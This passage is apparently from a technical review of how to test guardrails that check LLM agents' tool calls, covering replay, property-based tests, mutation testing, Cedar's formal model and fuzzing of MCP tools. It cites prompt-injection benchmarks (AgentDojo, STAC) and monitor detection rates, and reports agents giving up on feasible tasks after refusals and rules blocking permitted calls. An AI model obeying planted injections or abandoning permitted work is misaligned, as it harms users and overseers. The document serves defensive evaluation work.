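A rule can pass these checks and still misstate the policy. The benchmark's phone company tells its agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. During development, NOMOS turned this into a rule against sending a request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. When Yu and colleagues tested the rule on runs recorded without a guardrail, it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The same condition also guarded a tool that resumes a phone line, but it blocked none of 44 calls there, so only its use on payment requests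 needed repair.

Replay revealed the misreading because the benchmark judged success without using NOMOS's interpretation of the clause.

Yu and colleagues flag a rule for a particular tool if it refuses at least 90% of that tool's calls in successful runs. They justify this threshold with the payment-request rule, which is also the only faulty rule the check has caught. The check flagged none of the airline or shop rules, although one airline rule was too broad. That rule blocks all flight changes on basic economy tickets, but the policy allows customers to change the cabin if they keep the same flights. It wrongly blocked at least four calls in the replay. All the rules together refused 31 of 43 flight-change calls in successful runs (72%), which is below the threshold.

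### Violations with and without the guardrail

Yu and colleagues then ran a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model as the agent, with and without the guardrail. To count violations, they replayed both sets of runs through separate hand-written rules. For the airline, the share of database-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). For the shop, it fell from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582).

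These figures depend on how one reads the policy, which requires customers to confirm changes to the database. The hand-written rules require a new confirmation for each change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rates fall from 36.8% to 2.6% and from 13.6% to 5.3%.

An audit also found two kinds of violation in the shop that the hand-written rules missed. Adding them raised the shop's rate with the guardrail from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the guardrail had no rule for either. In its sample, the audit found no such gap for the airline. However, the hand-written airline rules and the guardrail make the same mistake about basic economy tickets, so comparing them could not reveal it.

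### Why replay misleads

In the replay, the guardrail refused 43 calls in the 98 successful airline runs and 66 calls in the 239 successful shop runs. If each refusal had made a different run fail, that many successes would have been lost. In the live trial, however, airline successes rose from 98 to 119 of 250 runs, and shop successes fell only from 239 to 229 of 456. Both changes could be due to chance, but the airline agent's rate of completing a task in all of two, three or four attempts rose significantly.

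In the replay, the airline's rule requiring a confirmation for each booking refused 5 of the 6 booking calls in successful runs. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the airline and shop refusals to agents that made a second change after a single confirmation. The recorded agents ran without the guardrail, so they had no reason to ask the customer again. A live agent that receives a refusal can ask, get a "yes" and then make the booking. Yu and colleagues don't report success on booking tasks separately, but their overall result shows that a high refusal rate in replay doesn't necessarily mean that live agents will fail more tasks.

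Replay is exact up to the first refusal in a run, but after that the recorded agent continues as though the refused call had gone through. *SafeMCP* (2026) points out that this problem doesn't arise if the guardrail ends the run at the first refusal, because there are no later calls to predict.

In principle, importance sampling could correct for this mismatch by reweighting whole runs instead of single calls. Let π(a | h) be the probability that an agent takes action a after history h. To estimate how a new agent would perform from an old agent's runs, each run gets the weight

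w = ∏ π_new(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

where the product covers all the steps in the run. *The Replay Gap* (2026), a study of switching models partway through a task, explains why this fails for long runs. If every action in a 50-step run is 10% less likely under the new agent, the weight is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. If every action is 10% more likely, it is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A few runs then dominate the estimate. Guardrails pose a worse problem, because runs recorded without one contain no refusals, so there are no suitable continuations to reweight.

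Replay can also understate the harm of a refusal. In one of Yu and colleagues' live runs, a customer confirmed a booking, but the call failed because of a data-format error. When the agent retried, the guardrail refused the call because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent then handed the customer to a human. A replay would show a single refusal, but not that the agent gave up. *AgentGuard* (2026), which tested learned guardrails on a coding agent, found that 55 of 300 runs lost useful work, and identifies agents giving up on feasible tasks as the main remaining problem.

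*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that agents handle refusals poorly because their training data contain few of them, but it found no study that tests this directly.

### Comparing guards on the same calls

Replay is good for comparing guards because every guard can check the same calls. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, used replay to study changes between an agent's decision and its action. Suppose an agent reads an order and decides to refund it, but a member of staff changes the order before the refund runs. The refund is still fine if staff only added a note, but not if they already refunded the order.

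Zheng and colleagues compared three kinds of guard on actions such as restarting jobs and deleting files. The first blocks an action if anything in the system has changed, the second blocks it only if the relevant record has changed, and the third rechecks whether the conditions for the action still hold. In scripted tests with 1,600 harmless changes, the first guard blocked 100% of the actions, the second 80% and the third none.

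All three guards stopped every unsafe action of the kinds the researchers had planned for. The third guard let through all five additional hazards outside its stated conditions, while the other two stopped three of them. Comparing the guards only on false blocks would favour the third and hide this weakness.

The researchers then replayed 3,456 calls that three small language models had generated. This exposed a fault in a variant of the second guard that relied on the model to supply the version number of the record it had read. The variant had allowed no unsafe actions in the scripted tests, where the version number was always right. With the models' own calls, 4.9% of its decisions led to unsafe actions. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong version number in 43.7% of its calls, and 14.7% of the guard's decisions for that model led to unsafe actions. A wrong number could match the record's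 new version by chance, in which case the guard missed the change. When the software recorded the version number itself, the same calls led to no unsafe actions.

Zheng and colleagues also measured what the models did after a refusal. In all 1,839 cases, trying again would have been unsafe.

| What the model received after the refusal | Share that tried again |
|---|---|
| A notice that the version had changed, and a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
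| The same notice, and the current record | 26.6% |
| A notice that a condition had failed, and the current record | 5.2% |
| The condition that failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

A replay would show the same refusal in every row, although its wording strongly affects how many more calls the guard receives.

### When the recordings lack approvals

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, used replay to measure missed attacks and false alarms. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting something or moving money. An existing program for monitoring event logs then checked recorded runs against these rules.

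Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to redirect an agent. With GPT-4o as the agent, the monitor flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 runs with no attack (29.3%). In AgentDojo's banking tasks, it flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. On STAC, a collection of attacks built from calls that look harmless individually, it flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that these rules could help select runs for human review but should not block calls.

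The false-alarm rate depends partly on the recordings. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and can't respond to anything the agent proposes, so none of the 6,899 runs contains an approval. A rule that blocks transfers without approval therefore blocks every transfer in these runs. In τ-bench, the customer keeps talking to the agent, and in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs the customer gives permission before the agent makes a change. A developer whose agent asks for approval should replay conversations in which users can give it.

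Rules did better when they used information in the recordings. In the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule on moving money with one that flags a transfer only if the recipient does not appear in earlier account data. This cut false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

A stricter version of this rule also checked that the recipient's details came from a lookup the agent had made. The two versions gave identical results on the original recordings, so replaying those alone would not have shown which was safer. The researchers then added a line of false account data to the flagged runs. The first version stopped flagging 94% of them, while the stricter version still flagged them all.

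Kekatos and colleagues recommend logging 12 fields for each event, including the time, the state before and after, the source of the data and an identifier for any approval. None of the three attack or risk benchmarks they examined recorded timestamps or structured state, so replay could not test rules that depend on either.

### Letting the agent respond

Developers can reduce replay's bias by letting the agent continue from the point where a refusal would have happened. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses this approach to study how well models diagnose other agents' failures. It restores the exact state before an action, replaces the action, lets the original agent continue and compares the result with a placebo. To test a guardrail, a developer could restore the state before the first call the guardrail would refuse, return the refusal message and see what the agent does. This requires an environment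 that can return to an earlier state, and it takes more compute than replay because the model has to run again.

A guardrail can also run in shadow mode, where it records its decisions on live traffic without enforcing them. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) tested this with a program that checks an agent's output, not its tool calls. On the first day, a check for repeated text raised a false alarm on a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. The developers fixed it the same day, and the program raised no alarms during the 26-day trial that followed. Their offline test set, which had only four harmless cases, showed no false alarms. Shadow mode has the same bias as replay because the agent never sees a refusal, but it tests the guardrail on current inputs.

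### Synthetic calls when the logs are private

Some developers can't use their customers' logs because the logs are private. For this reason, Beno, whose company makes a policy engine for coding agents, created a synthetic dataset of 2,643 tool calls in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026). Beno uses the dataset to grade models that decide which rules a call matches. The models' accuracy is no evidence of how well a deterministic guardrail works, but the method of building the dataset could help in testing one.

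The calls belong to 106 families, each based on one scenario, such as cleaning up a code repository. A family contains hazardous calls and hard negatives, which are harmless calls that resemble them, such as a note that quotes a deletion command without running it. A guardrail that searches for dangerous words would fail on these. The families also include calls that nobody could judge without more information.

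GPT-6 wrote the calls and labelled them against 28 rules. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again from a written rulebook without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels agreed 99.9% of the time before Beno's process resolved the differences. Agreement between two models doesn't rule out a shared mistake or a mistake in the rulebook.

Beno set aside 44 whole families, containing 1,108 calls, and sealed them before testing any model. Keeping families whole matters because two calls from the same scenario can be nearly identical. If one were in the development set and the other in the holdout, a developer could fix a rule for the first and get credit for handling the second.

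These precautions don't make the calls realistic. An earlier round already had a rulebook, blind labels and a sealed holdout, but Beno says its cases "still read like test fixtures". The final round was meant to be more realistic, with size targets based on Beno's own agent logs. Even so, 75% of the calls were under one kilobyte, compared with a target of 55%. The proportions of hazardous and harmless calls were also a design choice, so the dataset can't show how often a guardrail would fail in use.

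Beno counted false alarms both per rule and per call. With short rule definitions, a model called Jev 1.14 wrongly matched a rule in 2.49% of the checks where the rule did not apply. Because it checked every call against 23 rules, it would have interrupted 30.6% of the harmless calls. If the errors were independent, the figure would be about 44% (1 − (1 − 0.0249)²³). A deterministic guardrail with many rules can have the same problem, so developers should count how many harmless calls it blocks as well as the error rate of each rule.

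## What does property-based testing find that hand-written cases miss?

Every call in Beno's dataset needed a label giving the correct decision. Property-based testing avoids most of that work because one general rule replaces the individual labels.

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe such a test as a sampled check of the statement

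for all x in X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here f is the code under test, X is the set of possible inputs, pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and P is the property. For a guardrail, f is the guard and x is a call together with the state. The test runs in a loop:

1. A generator produces a valid input x.
2. The test runs f on x and checks whether P holds. A crash counts as a failure.
3. If P holds, the test draws another input, up to a set number. Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, tries 100 by default.
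4. If P fails, x is a counterexample, and the library shrinks it. It tries simpler versions, such as smaller numbers or shorter lists, and keeps any that still fail. It stops when it can't find a simpler one.

### Three properties for the refund guard

The code below tests three properties of the refund guard, using `guard`, `refund` and `LIMIT` from the first section.

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

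shop = {"orders": {"A17"}}

def decide(amount, state=shop):
    return guard(refund("A17", amount, "broken lamp"), state)

amounts = st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=5000)

@given(amounts)
def test_equal_amounts(n):
    assert decide(n) == decide(float(n)) == decide(str(n))

@given(amounts, amounts)
def test_higher_amount(a, b):
    low, high = sorted([a, b])
    if decide(low) != "allow":
        assert decide(high) != "allow"

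@given(st.lists(st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=100)))
def test_running_total(refunds):
    state = {"orders": {"A17"}, "refunded": {"A17": 0}}
    for n in refunds:
        if decide(n, state) == "allow":
            state["refunded"]["A17"] += n
    assert state["refunded"]["A17"] <= LIMIT
```

`test_equal_amounts` writes one amount as a whole number, a decimal and text, and checks that the guard makes the same decision each time. `test_higher_amount` checks that raising the amount never turns a refusal or a referral to a human into an "allow". `test_running_total` makes a series of refunds on one order and checks that the guard never allows more than 100 dollars in total without approval.

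The original guard fails two of these tests. It crashes on text, so `test_equal_amounts` fails on the first input, which shrinks to $1. It also ignores earlier refunds, so `test_running_total` fails on lists as short as two refunds, $1 followed by $100.

Suppose a programmer learns that an older tool sends amounts in cents, so they add a line that divides any amount of 1,000 or more by 100. The guard then treats a refund of 2,750 dollars as 27.50 and allows it. This change makes `test_higher_amount` fail, but the six hand-written tests still pass because their largest amount is 750.

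The property test might draw refunds of 430 and 2,750. The guard sends the smaller one to a human and allows the larger, so the test fails. Shrinking can then lower the smaller refund to 101 but no further, because the guard correctly allows 100. It can lower the larger refund to 1,000 but no further, because the guard sends 999 to a human. The final pair, 101 and 1,000, marks the limit and the point where the new line takes effect.

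The table shows how the tests do on three versions of the guard, each with only one fault.

| Fault | Six hand-written tests | Equal amounts | Higher amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes on amounts sent as text | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| Treats 1,000 or more as cents | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Ignores earlier refunds | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |

A guard that refuses every call would pass all three property tests. In a similar example from Naziri and colleagues, a sorting function that loses some of the items still passes a test that checks only whether its output is in order. The hand-written tests that expect "allow" would catch the guard that refuses everything, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

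The properties also depend on the policy to different degrees. `test_equal_amounts` and `test_higher_amount` only compare the guard's decisions with each other, so they work even if the tester has the wrong limit in mind, though they won't reveal that the limit is wrong. `test_running_total` assumes that the limit applies to the whole order, so a programmer who thinks it applies to each refund wouldn't write that test.

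Some policy languages can't express a running total. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that standard policies in Cedar, AWS's rule language, consider only the current request. An extension called Dogwood lets policies also consider the session's history, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Dogwood has an operator that sums a value over earlier calls.

### What the generator leaves out

A property covers every valid input, but the test tries only the inputs its generator can produce. If a generator draws whole amounts evenly from 1 to 5,000, about 29% of pairs reveal the fault with cents, so 100 tries will almost certainly find it, but a generator that stops at 999 never will. `test_running_total` misses the fault because its refunds only go up to 100 dollars. It would catch the fault with amounts up to 5,000.

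A generator can also produce too many inputs that fail for uninteresting reasons. Suppose it generates order numbers made of a letter and two digits. There are 2,600 of these, and the test shop has at most two orders, so the guard would refuse at least 99.9% of the calls before checking the amount. The code above avoids this by always using an order that exists.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem on a larger scale. Cedar's tests generate policies, stored data and requests. If a generator creates these independently, the policies mostly refer to things that don't exist, and the tests mainly exercise error-handling code. The main generator therefore starts with a schema that defines what kinds of users and resources exist, then creates data that fits the schema, and then policies and requests that refer to the data.

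In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions this generator produced were just "true" or "false", so they tested very little. A newer generator that builds expressions of many types reduced this to 9.7%. The team also kept a generator that produces badly typed conditions, because one that only makes valid policies never tests the error handling.

One of the generators reached every line of the relevant code even though many of its inputs only led to errors, so line coverage didn't reveal the problem. As Disselkoen and colleagues point out, the same line can behave very differently depending on the state of the program.

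### Imitating recorded calls, or avoiding them

A tester with recorded calls can fit the generator to them. *Inputs from Hell* (Pavese, Soremekun and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that uses a grammar, which is a set of rules describing every valid input. The method counts how often each option in the grammar occurs in some sample inputs. It can then generate new inputs with the same proportions, or invert the proportions to produce valid but unusual inputs.

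To invert them, the method gives each option a weight of 1 divided by its count, then scales the weights to add up to 1. In the invented refund data, 98 of every 100 amounts are numbers and 2 are text. The inverted probability of text is

(1/2) / (1/98 + 1/2) = 0.98

so 98% of the generated amounts are text. An option that never occurs in the samples gets infinite weight and therefore takes all the probability. If the grammar also allowed an empty amount, and the recordings contained none, the inverted generator would produce only empty amounts and never test text. A tester would need to mix several generators to cover both.

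Pavese and colleagues tried this on eleven Java programs, nine of which read JSON, the format of most tool arguments. For each input format, they learned the proportions from only five sample files. With imitated inputs, most programs called their internal functions in roughly the same proportions as with the samples, although a statistical test was inconclusive for several. With inverted inputs, every program called between 6 and 25 functions it had never called on the samples. Two of the unusual inputs also crashed a JavaScript interpreter. Inversion made little difference for the style-sheet format CSS, because the samples used its options almost equally.

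For the refund guard, the two approaches would find different faults. Suppose 5% of recorded refunds are between 101 and 999 dollars, and 0.1% are between 1,000 and 10,000. If the generator imitates these figures, the chance that a pair of amounts reveals the fault with cents is

2 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0001

and 100 tries have about a 1% chance of finding it. A generator that favours rare amounts would do much better. But for a property of a single call, an imitating generator also gives an estimate of how often real calls break the property, which an inverted one doesn't.

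The estimate depends on how well the generator matches real use. Pavese and colleagues' method learns each choice separately, so it might learn that 2% of amounts are text and 10% of notes are long, but not that text amounts and long notes usually occur together. It also generated much shorter names than those in the real files. Replaying the recorded calls avoids both problems, but covers only inputs that have already occurred.

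### One policy at four entry points

In Shaw's study, generated cases exposed a fault in the guardrail system Oathpost that hand-written cases had missed. Oathpost checks a tool call at one of four entry points: a wrapper in the agent's own code, a gateway in front of a tool server, a proxy on the network, or a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. All four should send the call to the same central service, which applies the policy and records its decision.

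Oathpost comes with 186 test cases. Shaw sent them through the four entry points, and they found no fault in any of five runs.

Shaw then generated 1,360 more cases without expected decisions. The property was that every entry point able to carry a case should give the same result, and that the two policy engines inside the central service should agree. Shaw built the cases from a systematic grid instead of drawing them at random. The grid combined each kind of rule with values that different software is known to read differently, such as very large integers, numbers written as text, look-alike characters and alternative spellings of a network address.

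With the generated cases included, each run compared 1,865 results from the gateway, proxy and hook with those from the wrapper, and all of them matched. But in five generated cases, each with a very large integer, the hook never consulted the central service and produced no decision to compare. The other three entry points sent these calls to the service, which denied them.

The cause was the hook's check on the size of the arguments. The check used a library that couldn't process such large integers, and it treated any error from the library as a sign that the input was too big. The central service would have accepted the numbers and denied the calls. Tests of the policy engines couldn't have found this, because the calls didn't reach the engines.

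None of the packaged cases contained an integer that large. Oathpost had a separate check for such values, but it covered only the wrapper and the proxy. When writing cases by hand, it is easy to think of the right input but not try it everywhere it matters. A grid avoids this mistake by trying every input in every place.

The matching results cover only the cases that each entry point could carry. The hook could not carry 1,188 (77%) of the 1,540 cases that the central service could evaluate. Most of this gap came from how the test software was set up, so the rules in those cases might work through the hook, but the tests don't show that they do.

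Comparing decisions can also miss a fault that hasn't yet caused a wrong decision. In another experiment, Shaw made the gateway, proxy and hook drop the arguments from every call. The tests flagged all 217 affected cases, but they caught 97 of them only by also comparing the request that the service received with the original call. In those 97 cases, the decision was the same without the arguments. A later change to the policy could make the missing arguments matter.

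### Mutating the policy engines

Shaw also used mutation testing to measure how many faults the cases could detect. Oathpost builds differential testing into the running system. Its two engines implement the same rules separately, one in Python and one in Rego, a policy language. If they disagree about which rules a call breaks, the central service does not return a decision.

Shaw created 350 mutants of the engines and their helper code, each with one small change, such as a reversed comparison, a deleted "not" or a missing condition. Seven gave no result, mostly because they wouldn't load. The table shows the results of running the packaged and generated cases against the other 343.

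| Strongest sign of the fault | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The engines disagreed on at least one case | 228 | 66% |
| An engine failed, or the policy could not be compiled | 17 | 5% |
| The engines differed only in how they rewrote the arguments | 7 | 2% |
| Only a hand-written expected decision was wrong | 5 | 1% |
| No case revealed the change | 86 | 25% |

For the 66%, the live system would refuse to decide on the affected calls. By default, an undecided call goes ahead and raises an alert, so such a fault could still cause a false allow. If the operator has set the system to block undecided calls, the worst result is a false block. The seven mutants that changed only the rewriting are harder to notice. A policy can require the system to rewrite a call before it runs, for example by removing an access key, but the live check doesn't compare these rewrites. A faulty engine could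 therefore leave the key in place without causing a disagreement.

Comparing two engines also can't reveal a fault that they share. Oathpost's two engines use the same helper code for tasks such as interpreting network addresses and file paths. If two refund engines both used a helper that dropped the cents from an amount, both would read 100.50 dollars as 100 and allow it. Of the 108 mutants in Oathpost's shared helpers, five made both engines give the same wrong answer, and only cases with hand-written expected decisions exposed them. Another 38 survived every case.

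Some surviving mutants, called equivalent mutants, are harmless because the change doesn't affect what the program does. For example, deleting a check for an empty value makes no difference if the next line already handles empty values. After reading the code, Shaw judged that most of the 45 survivors in the Rego engine were either equivalent or would matter only for inputs that no case contained. The 25% is therefore an upper bound on the share of mutants that were unnoticed real faults.

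It can be hard to tell whether a surviving mutant is equivalent to the original guard. Suppose a mutation changes the refund guard's condition from "over 100" to "101 or more". The six hand-written tests and the three property tests all still pass, because they use only whole dollars. The mutant is equivalent if the shop only gives refunds in whole dollars. But if it also refunds cents, the mutant allows a refund of 100.50 without approval, and the tests should include amounts with cents.

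The generated cases added little to the tests of the engines. The packaged cases alone caught 243 mutants, and the generated ones brought the total to 249. The generated cases were more useful at the entry points. Shaw made 149 mutants of the code there, and 73 survived the packaged cases. In two of those 73, an entry point no longer reported on whose authority the agent was acting, and generated cases caught both.

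All of these results come from one system. Shaw built it, designed the faults and ran the tests. Another system might have more faults, or faults of a kind that Shaw didn't think to plant.

### Cedar and its formal model

When two engines disagree, a tester still has to work out which is wrong. Cedar's developers have a stronger basis for comparison because they compare the production code with a short model of the language's core, written in Lean so that a computer can check proofs about it. Cedar serves as a guardrail in one of AWS's agent products, where it decides which tool calls to allow, as AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains.

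The developers proved several properties of the model, including that a request is denied if any "forbid" rule matches and that the order of the rules never matters. The production code is written in Rust and is about ten times as long as the model. The developers judged that tools for proving Rust code correct were not yet good enough, so they test this code against the model. Every day, a program generates millions of policies and requests and runs both versions on them. The developers also use property-based tests for parts of the code that have no model. One writes out a policy as text, reads it back in and checks that nothing has changed.

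By 2024, Disselkoen and colleagues had found 21 bugs through testing.

| What the test checked | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| The code that decides requests agrees with the model | 6 |
| The validator, which checks policies before use, agrees with the model | 4 |
| Policies that pass the validator never cause type errors | 3 |
| A policy stays the same after being written out and read back | 8 |

Work on the proofs uncovered four more bugs, all in the validator. In one, the model of the validator ran forever on certain inputs. The random tests had missed this because they were extremely unlikely to generate such an input.

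The model wasn't always right when the two versions disagreed. In one case, it rejected a valid way of writing a network address. In another, the two versions measured text length in different units, and the developers eventually removed the feature because it confused users. A guard that limits a refund note's length could have the same problem if the payment service counts characters differently.

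Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed. Three needed inputs that the generators failed to produce, and one of these was in the operation that checks whether a user belongs to a group. Three involved malformed policies or schemas, which the tests didn't systematically generate. The other three were in functions that the tests never called. Longer runs would have helped with at most three of the nine.

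Cedar's tests run for about 12 hours each night, and the project doesn't release a new version unless they pass, according to *Verifying Cedar Policy's correctness with property-based and differential response testing* (Käldström, 2026), a talk by one of its maintainers.

All this shows that Cedar applies a policy correctly, but the policy itself may not be what its author wanted. In the AWS example from the first section, a correct engine would still block a refund of exactly 500 dollars, because the rule used "less than". To check the policy itself, developers can use a solver, a program that reasons about all possible inputs at once and either proves a property or returns a counterexample.

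Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a solver-based tool for another policy language, CEL. In one example, a rule's author assumed that every network port was either at most 80 or above 1024, and the tool immediately returned port 81 as a counterexample. A random test that drew 100 ports evenly from the 65,536 possible ones would have about a 77% chance of finding a port in that gap, while one that drew from all 64-bit integers would have almost no chance. If a possible violation depends on a custom function that the solver-based tool can't interpret, the tool reports the result as inconclusive.

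A solver's answer can also be wrong if the policy is translated into logic incorrectly. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) proved that Cedar's translation is correct and found subtle bugs in it in the process. A demonstration tool built on this work checked eight sample applications and found possible mistakes in the policies of three. The median query took under 40 milliseconds to solve, fast enough to run after every policy change. Developers could use such a tool to prove that a larger refund is never easier to get approved, but they would still have to think of that property.

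### Can models write the properties?

Naziri and colleagues studied two tools that use a language model to write property-based tests. With Proptest-AI, the model writes tests from a feature's documentation. Agentic-PBT lets the model read the code, run its tests and revise any that seem to raise false alarms. They tried both tools on 30 features from each of ten programs, which included databases, compilers and a job scheduler but no guardrails.

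With Claude Opus 5, each tool cost about $2.20 per feature. Agentic-PBT wrote 2,352 valid tests and Proptest-AI wrote 6,853. Two researchers examined 30 reported failures from each tool and judged nine of Agentic-PBT's (30%) and four of Proptest-AI's (13%) to be real faults. The samples are too small to show that Agentic-PBT is more accurate, but with either tool, someone would have to sort through many failures caused by incorrect tests.

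In a separate search for bugs, Naziri and colleagues ran Agentic-PBT on 742 features. A model filtered the failures, and the researchers checked each remaining one before reporting it. They filed 180 reports, of which maintainers have confirmed 109 and rejected three. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. The low rejection rate reflects the filtering as well as the quality of the tests.

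Of the 180 reports, 24 concerned crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. In the other 156, the program ran normally but gave a wrong result, as a guardrail does when it makes a false allow. To catch such a fault, a test must state what the program should do. In a weighted sample of Agentic-PBT's tests, that statement came from the documentation in 78% of cases and from code in 14%. A guardrail's written policy could serve the same purpose as the documentation. Properties taken from the guardrail's own code are riskier because they may repeat its mistakes.

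Agentic-PBT also instructs the model to leave out some valid inputs when it can't generate all of them without including invalid ones. This reduces false alarms, but it suits ordinary software better than guardrails. A model testing the refund guard might decide that text amounts are invalid and stop generating them, even though agents send them in real use. In a similar case from the study, the model reported a failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused it. Naziri and colleagues recommend that such tools record the inputs they exclude. A guardrail developer could compare that record with the calls that agents have actually made.

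## What does fuzzing add when the inputs are tool arguments?

A property-based test usually generates each input independently of how the program behaved on earlier ones. Many fuzzers instead keep any input that makes the program run code no earlier input reached, and build new inputs from it.

### The coverage-guided loop

Testers call this method coverage-guided fuzzing. Vikram and Padhye (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, describe the usual procedure:

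1. The tester supplies some example inputs, called seeds, which form the initial pool.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from the pool and mutates it, for example by flipping bits or by inserting or deleting bytes.
3. It runs the program on the new input and records which branches the program takes. A branch is one possible outcome of a condition in the code.
4. If the input took a branch that nothing in the pool had taken, it joins the pool. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it.

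Fuzzing helps because the fuzzer keeps inputs that pass part of a check and mutates them further. Suppose order numbers must begin with "ORD", and the program checks one letter at a time. A random string of bytes has that prefix about once in 256³ tries, or 17 million. A fuzzer that keeps the first input with a correct "O" can then work on the "R". If it always changes the right byte, it needs about 256 tries per letter, or 768 in total. Real mutations often hit the wrong byte, so the actual number is higher, but still far below 17 million.

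The refund guard is too small to benefit much from coverage guidance, since six hand-written tests already reach every line. Coverage guidance would help with the faulty version that treats amounts of 1,000 or more as cents, because that version has an extra branch for them. It wouldn't help with the version that ignores earlier refunds, which has no code for adding refunds up and so no new branch for the fuzzer to find. The method suits guards with a lot of code, such as command checkers that contain a parser.

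### Getting past the schema check

If a fuzzer mutates the raw JSON of a refund call, many changes will break a bracket or misspell an argument's name. The parser or the schema check rejects these calls, so few mutated calls reach the guard. In *ToolFuzz*, Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) ran the well-known fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop on an agent's tool for several hours, and it found no input that resembled real use by an agent.

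One solution is to let the fuzzer mutate the choices behind a call instead of its text. The function below turns any non-empty string of bytes into a well-formed refund call, using `refund` from the first section:

```python
def decode(data):
    amount = int.from_bytes(data[1:3], "big")
    if data[0] % 2 == 1:
        amount = str(amount)
    return refund("A17", amount, data[3:].decode("latin-1"))
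```

The first byte determines whether the amount is a number or text, the next two set its value, and the rest become the note. The bytes 0, 0, 75 give a refund of 75 dollars. Changing the first byte to 1 sends the same amount as text, which crashes the guard, while changing the second byte to 1 instead raises the amount to 331 dollars. The fuzzer still mutates bytes, but every result is a call with all its arguments. In a more complex generator, changing an early byte can alter almost everything that follows, so the fuzzer has more difficulty making small changes to a promising input.

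The generator needs to produce text amounts only if they can reach the guard, and a schema check may reject them first. But software doesn't always enforce the schema it declares. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined two official libraries for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. They found 13 rules in the specification that the Python library did not enforce and 19 that the TypeScript library did not. For example, the Python library accepted 1001 in a field limited to values between 0 and 1. Both libraries passed every applicable check in the protocol's official test suite despite these gaps. The gaps concern the protocol's own messages, not the arguments of particular tools, but a tester should still confirm that the schema check rejects an input before leaving it out of the generator.

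### A bad call usually returns normally

In classic fuzzing, a program fails only if it crashes or hangs, as *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) explains. This oracle works for any program and would catch the refund guard's crash on text. It would miss the fault with cents, because the guard returns "allow" for a refund of 2,750 dollars and the payment goes through without an error.

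A fuzzer therefore needs another way to recognise a bad result. It can check a property, as in the previous section, or observe what the call does, as Li did for shell commands. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, applied the second approach to tools from open-source MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. ToFu tests each tool in four steps:

1. It reads the tool's name, description and argument schema.
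2. A language model, GPT-4.1, selects relevant checks from a fixed list of 74. Each check concerns a kind of input, such as a file path or a web address, and comes with a security property and the evidence that would show a violation.
3. The model writes about 11 seed calls that target the selected checks. A coverage-guided fuzzer then mutates the arguments within the schema for 60 seconds, which allows roughly 2,600 calls.
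4. Ordinary code decides whether a call violated a property.

For Python tools, ToFu records which files the tool opens, which programs it starts and which network addresses it contacts. A path check can then compare the file that the tool actually opened with the folder it should stay in. ToFu can't see inside JavaScript tools this way, so it relies on their responses. If V(x) means that a check forbids input x, and T(x) is the tool's response, ToFu reports a violation when

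V(x) and not Reject(T(x))

The model helps define "reject" in advance. For each selected check of this kind, it generates a rule for whether the tool must return an error, may return a harmless fallback such as an empty list, or should accept the input. A wrong rule can cause a false report, even though the model never evaluates an actual run.

One tool was described as taking screenshots of web pages, but its schema required only a valid address. ToFu found that the tool would also return images of files on the server's own disk. These calls fitted the schema and didn't cause a crash.

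Of the 74 checks, 27 run only if the model selects them. Another 11 run on every call, 35 run whenever the relevant evidence appears, and one never runs.

### How many of the reports were real

ToFu produced 508 reports. Ananto and colleagues then reproduced bugs, read the code and considered each server's purpose, so that they wouldn't count intended behavior, such as a script runner running scripts, as a vulnerability. They dismissed 103 reports (20%) as not vulnerable and removed 152 as duplicates. The remaining 253 bugs affected 343 tools in 118 of the 273 servers.

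| What the tool did | Verified bugs |
|---|---|
| Returned part of its input without making it safe to display | 115 |
| Accessed files outside the permitted area | 64 |
| Wrote input to a log in a way that could fake log entries | 58 |
| Contacted a network address it should have refused | 7 |
| Read a sensitive file and sent its contents out | 5 |
| Let input change the command it ran | 3 |
| Left a temporary file behind | 1 |

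The first and third rows make up 68% of the bugs. How much harm they do depends on what happens to the text afterwards, such as whether a browser displays it. The 79 bugs involving files, network addresses, sensitive data and commands most resemble violations of a guardrail's policy.

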